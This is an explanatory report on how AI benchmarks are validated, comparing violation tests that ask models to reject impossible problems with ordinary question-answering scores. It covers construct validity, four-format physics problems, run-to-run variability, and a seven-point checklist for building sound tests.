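Across all 14 models, the Spearman correlation between the number of problems solved and the number of impossible problems rejected was 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 14 models, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.9. The rankings agreed broadly, but five models that solved between 13 and 19 problems rejected between 3 and 28 of the impossible ones.

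Testing whether models reject impossible problems also remained informative when they could solve nearly all the solvable ones. On an easier set of 52 problems, Claude Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 solved all of them and Opus 5 solved at least 45. But the three models together failed to reject 23 of 60 impossible problems of the same difficulty.

Some of the disagreement between the two scores comes from the answer format. Once "flawed" was an allowed status, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, and Opus 5 also rejected all 30. A low rejection score therefore doesn't show that a model can't find the flaw. But someone using the ordinary format still doesn't get a usable warning.

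### Correlations and construct validity

In psychology, a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures the trait it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics cares about its test score only as evidence of that ability. Leaked questions, wrong answer keys, and scores that shift with seemingly trivial changes of wording weaken that evidence.

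Researchers often check whether scores on a new test correlate with scores on tests of related abilities. Luo and colleagues report that scores on ConservationBench, the test with poured liquid and coins, correlate substantially with scores on all nine visual benchmarks they examined. These include PhysBench, which tests physical understanding, and Video-MME, which tests general video understanding. They conclude that ConservationBench captures a general factor of visual physical understanding.

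Kearns gives a reason to doubt this. When researchers apply standard psychological methods to the scores of many language models, they tend to find one dominant factor, and he shows that it largely reflects model size. Larger models do better at most things, so two benchmarks can correlate even if they test different abilities. His data came from language models, but larger vision-language models also did somewhat better on ConservationBench's changed videos.

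The correlations also complicate the case for using ConservationBench as an alternative to ordinary benchmarks. A strong correlation suggests that ConservationBench measures a real ability, but also that the other nine benchmarks already provide much of the same information. To show that it adds information, researchers would have to test whether its scores predict performance on a practical task better than model size and ordinary benchmark scores do.

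The forecasting study by Paleka and colleagues comes closest to such a check, because it compared both consistency and MMLU scores with what later happened. Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did.

Nobody appears to have made the comparison in accounting. Panda suggests that the ability to check accounts may be separate from the ability to answer financial questions, because a checker has to distinguish real errors from harmless gaps. He calls this a hypothesis and says testing it would require scores from the same models on a question-answering benchmark such as FinanceBench or FinQA.

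His own results fit the hypothesis, since Claude Sonnet 4 did far better than newer models such as GPT-5.5. But the misleading checklist in his prompt could also explain that ranking.

### The same problem in four forms

Another way to check a result marked against an answer key is to ask the same question in different forms. *SEEPHYS PRO* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,000 physics problems. The first form is all text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. The third also moves the labels and quantities into the diagram, and the fourth is a single image with the problem written by hand. The physics and the correct answer stay the same in all four.

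| | Text only | Structure in diagram | Labels in diagram too | Handwritten image | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Chinese high-school students | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

All three models beat the 100 students on the text version, but none matched them on getting all four forms right. The text score alone would therefore overstate how dependably these models solve physics problems. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from 800 of the problems and the others from the remaining 200.

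The models were inconsistent for at least two reasons. They had difficulty reading diagrams, since the largest average drop came when the labels moved into the picture. Their answers also varied by chance. GPT-5.4 solved about 75 of its 800 problems in the handwritten form but not in text, although the handwritten form was harder overall. Yang and Wang found similar variation when they repeated identical questions. GPT-6-Sol solved 24 of their 25 ordinary problems at least once in three runs, but only 16 in all three.

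Requiring several right answers for credit lowers scores, which can make models look less reliable than they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get whole families right. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all four right 89% of the time, so most of the drop comes from the stricter scoring.

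SeePhys Pro tests whether a model gives the same correct answer when a problem is presented in four different forms. All four forms are valid, so it is not a violation test and does not show whether the model would reject an impossible circuit.

Xiang and colleagues also trained models on physics problems with every image blanked out, which made the problems unsolvable as given. The models' accuracy on normal problems with images still improved. Further controls suggested that the models had learned from the remaining text and from regularities in the data. Higher accuracy on a visual benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model has become better at using images.

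### Where violation tests are less reliable

Violation tests also have shortcuts, such as the spliced background noise in IntPhys and the stray decimals in Panda's altered accounts. They can also become too easy to separate the best models. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible engineering problems.

Rejection scores can also be less repeatable than solving scores. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems. When Yang and Wang repeated the test about a day later with the same prompts, it rejected 12. The number of possible problems it solved went from 29 to 28. Anthropic may have changed the model it was serving, or the model's answers may vary more than the first three runs showed.

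This retest did not reproduce a result that had looked like good evidence for the value of violation tests. In the first round, Yang and Wang compared Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8 on 21 of the pairs. Opus 5 rejected 15 impossible problems that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 accepted. The two models' solving scores did not differ significantly, so the rejection test seemed to have found an improvement that an ordinary benchmark would miss. In the second round, those counts were 2 and 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

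A developer could also raise a model's rejection score by making it more suspicious, but the model might then solve fewer of the possible problems. With the "flawed" status, Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 30 possible problems instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29. Sonnet 5.5 rejected three more impossible problems, but the number of pairs in which it got both problems right fell from 26 to 25.

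Finally, violation tests apply only where an invariant exists. No conservation law or accounting identity would reveal that a model has the wrong date for a treaty or the wrong dose for a drug. Question-answering benchmarks can test such facts if the answer key is right.

Violation tests are therefore not always more reliable than question-answering benchmarks at showing whether a model tracks the truth. A twin pair shows how the same model responds when the claim is false, which an ordinary question does not. But if researchers build the pairs carelessly or run the test only once, the score can be as misleading as one from a benchmark with a bad answer key.

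### A checklist for a sound test

The failures in the studies above suggest seven requirements for a violation test.

- Pair each impossible item with a possible one. Without such pairs, a model could get full marks on ConserveBench's three-image items by always answering "same".
- Report false alarms next to rejections. On rejections alone, GPT-5.5, which flagged all of Panda's accounts, would look as good as Claude Sonnet 4.
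- Build a shortcut detector, a simple program that ignores the rule under test, and see how well it scores. V-JEPA's result on IntPhys stood for 21 months before researchers published one.
- Compute each label in two independent ways. The makers of BrokenMath had to withdraw three theorems whose falsehood they could not establish.
- Declare what is exact and what is complete. Panda's prompt told models to tolerate small rounding differences, but not that the statements left out some lines, which probably contributed to the false alarms.
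- Score recognition and report separately. Anyone who read only the status in Yang and Wang's test would miss the flaws that recent Anthropic models had pointed out in their replies.
- Repeat the test on another day. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 all but vanished within about a day.

These precautions limit the size of a test. Yang and Wang had only 30 pairs, each requiring two calls of up to 45 minutes per model. Thirty pairs are enough to distinguish a model that rejects 3 impossible problems from one that rejects 28, but not to rank the best models.
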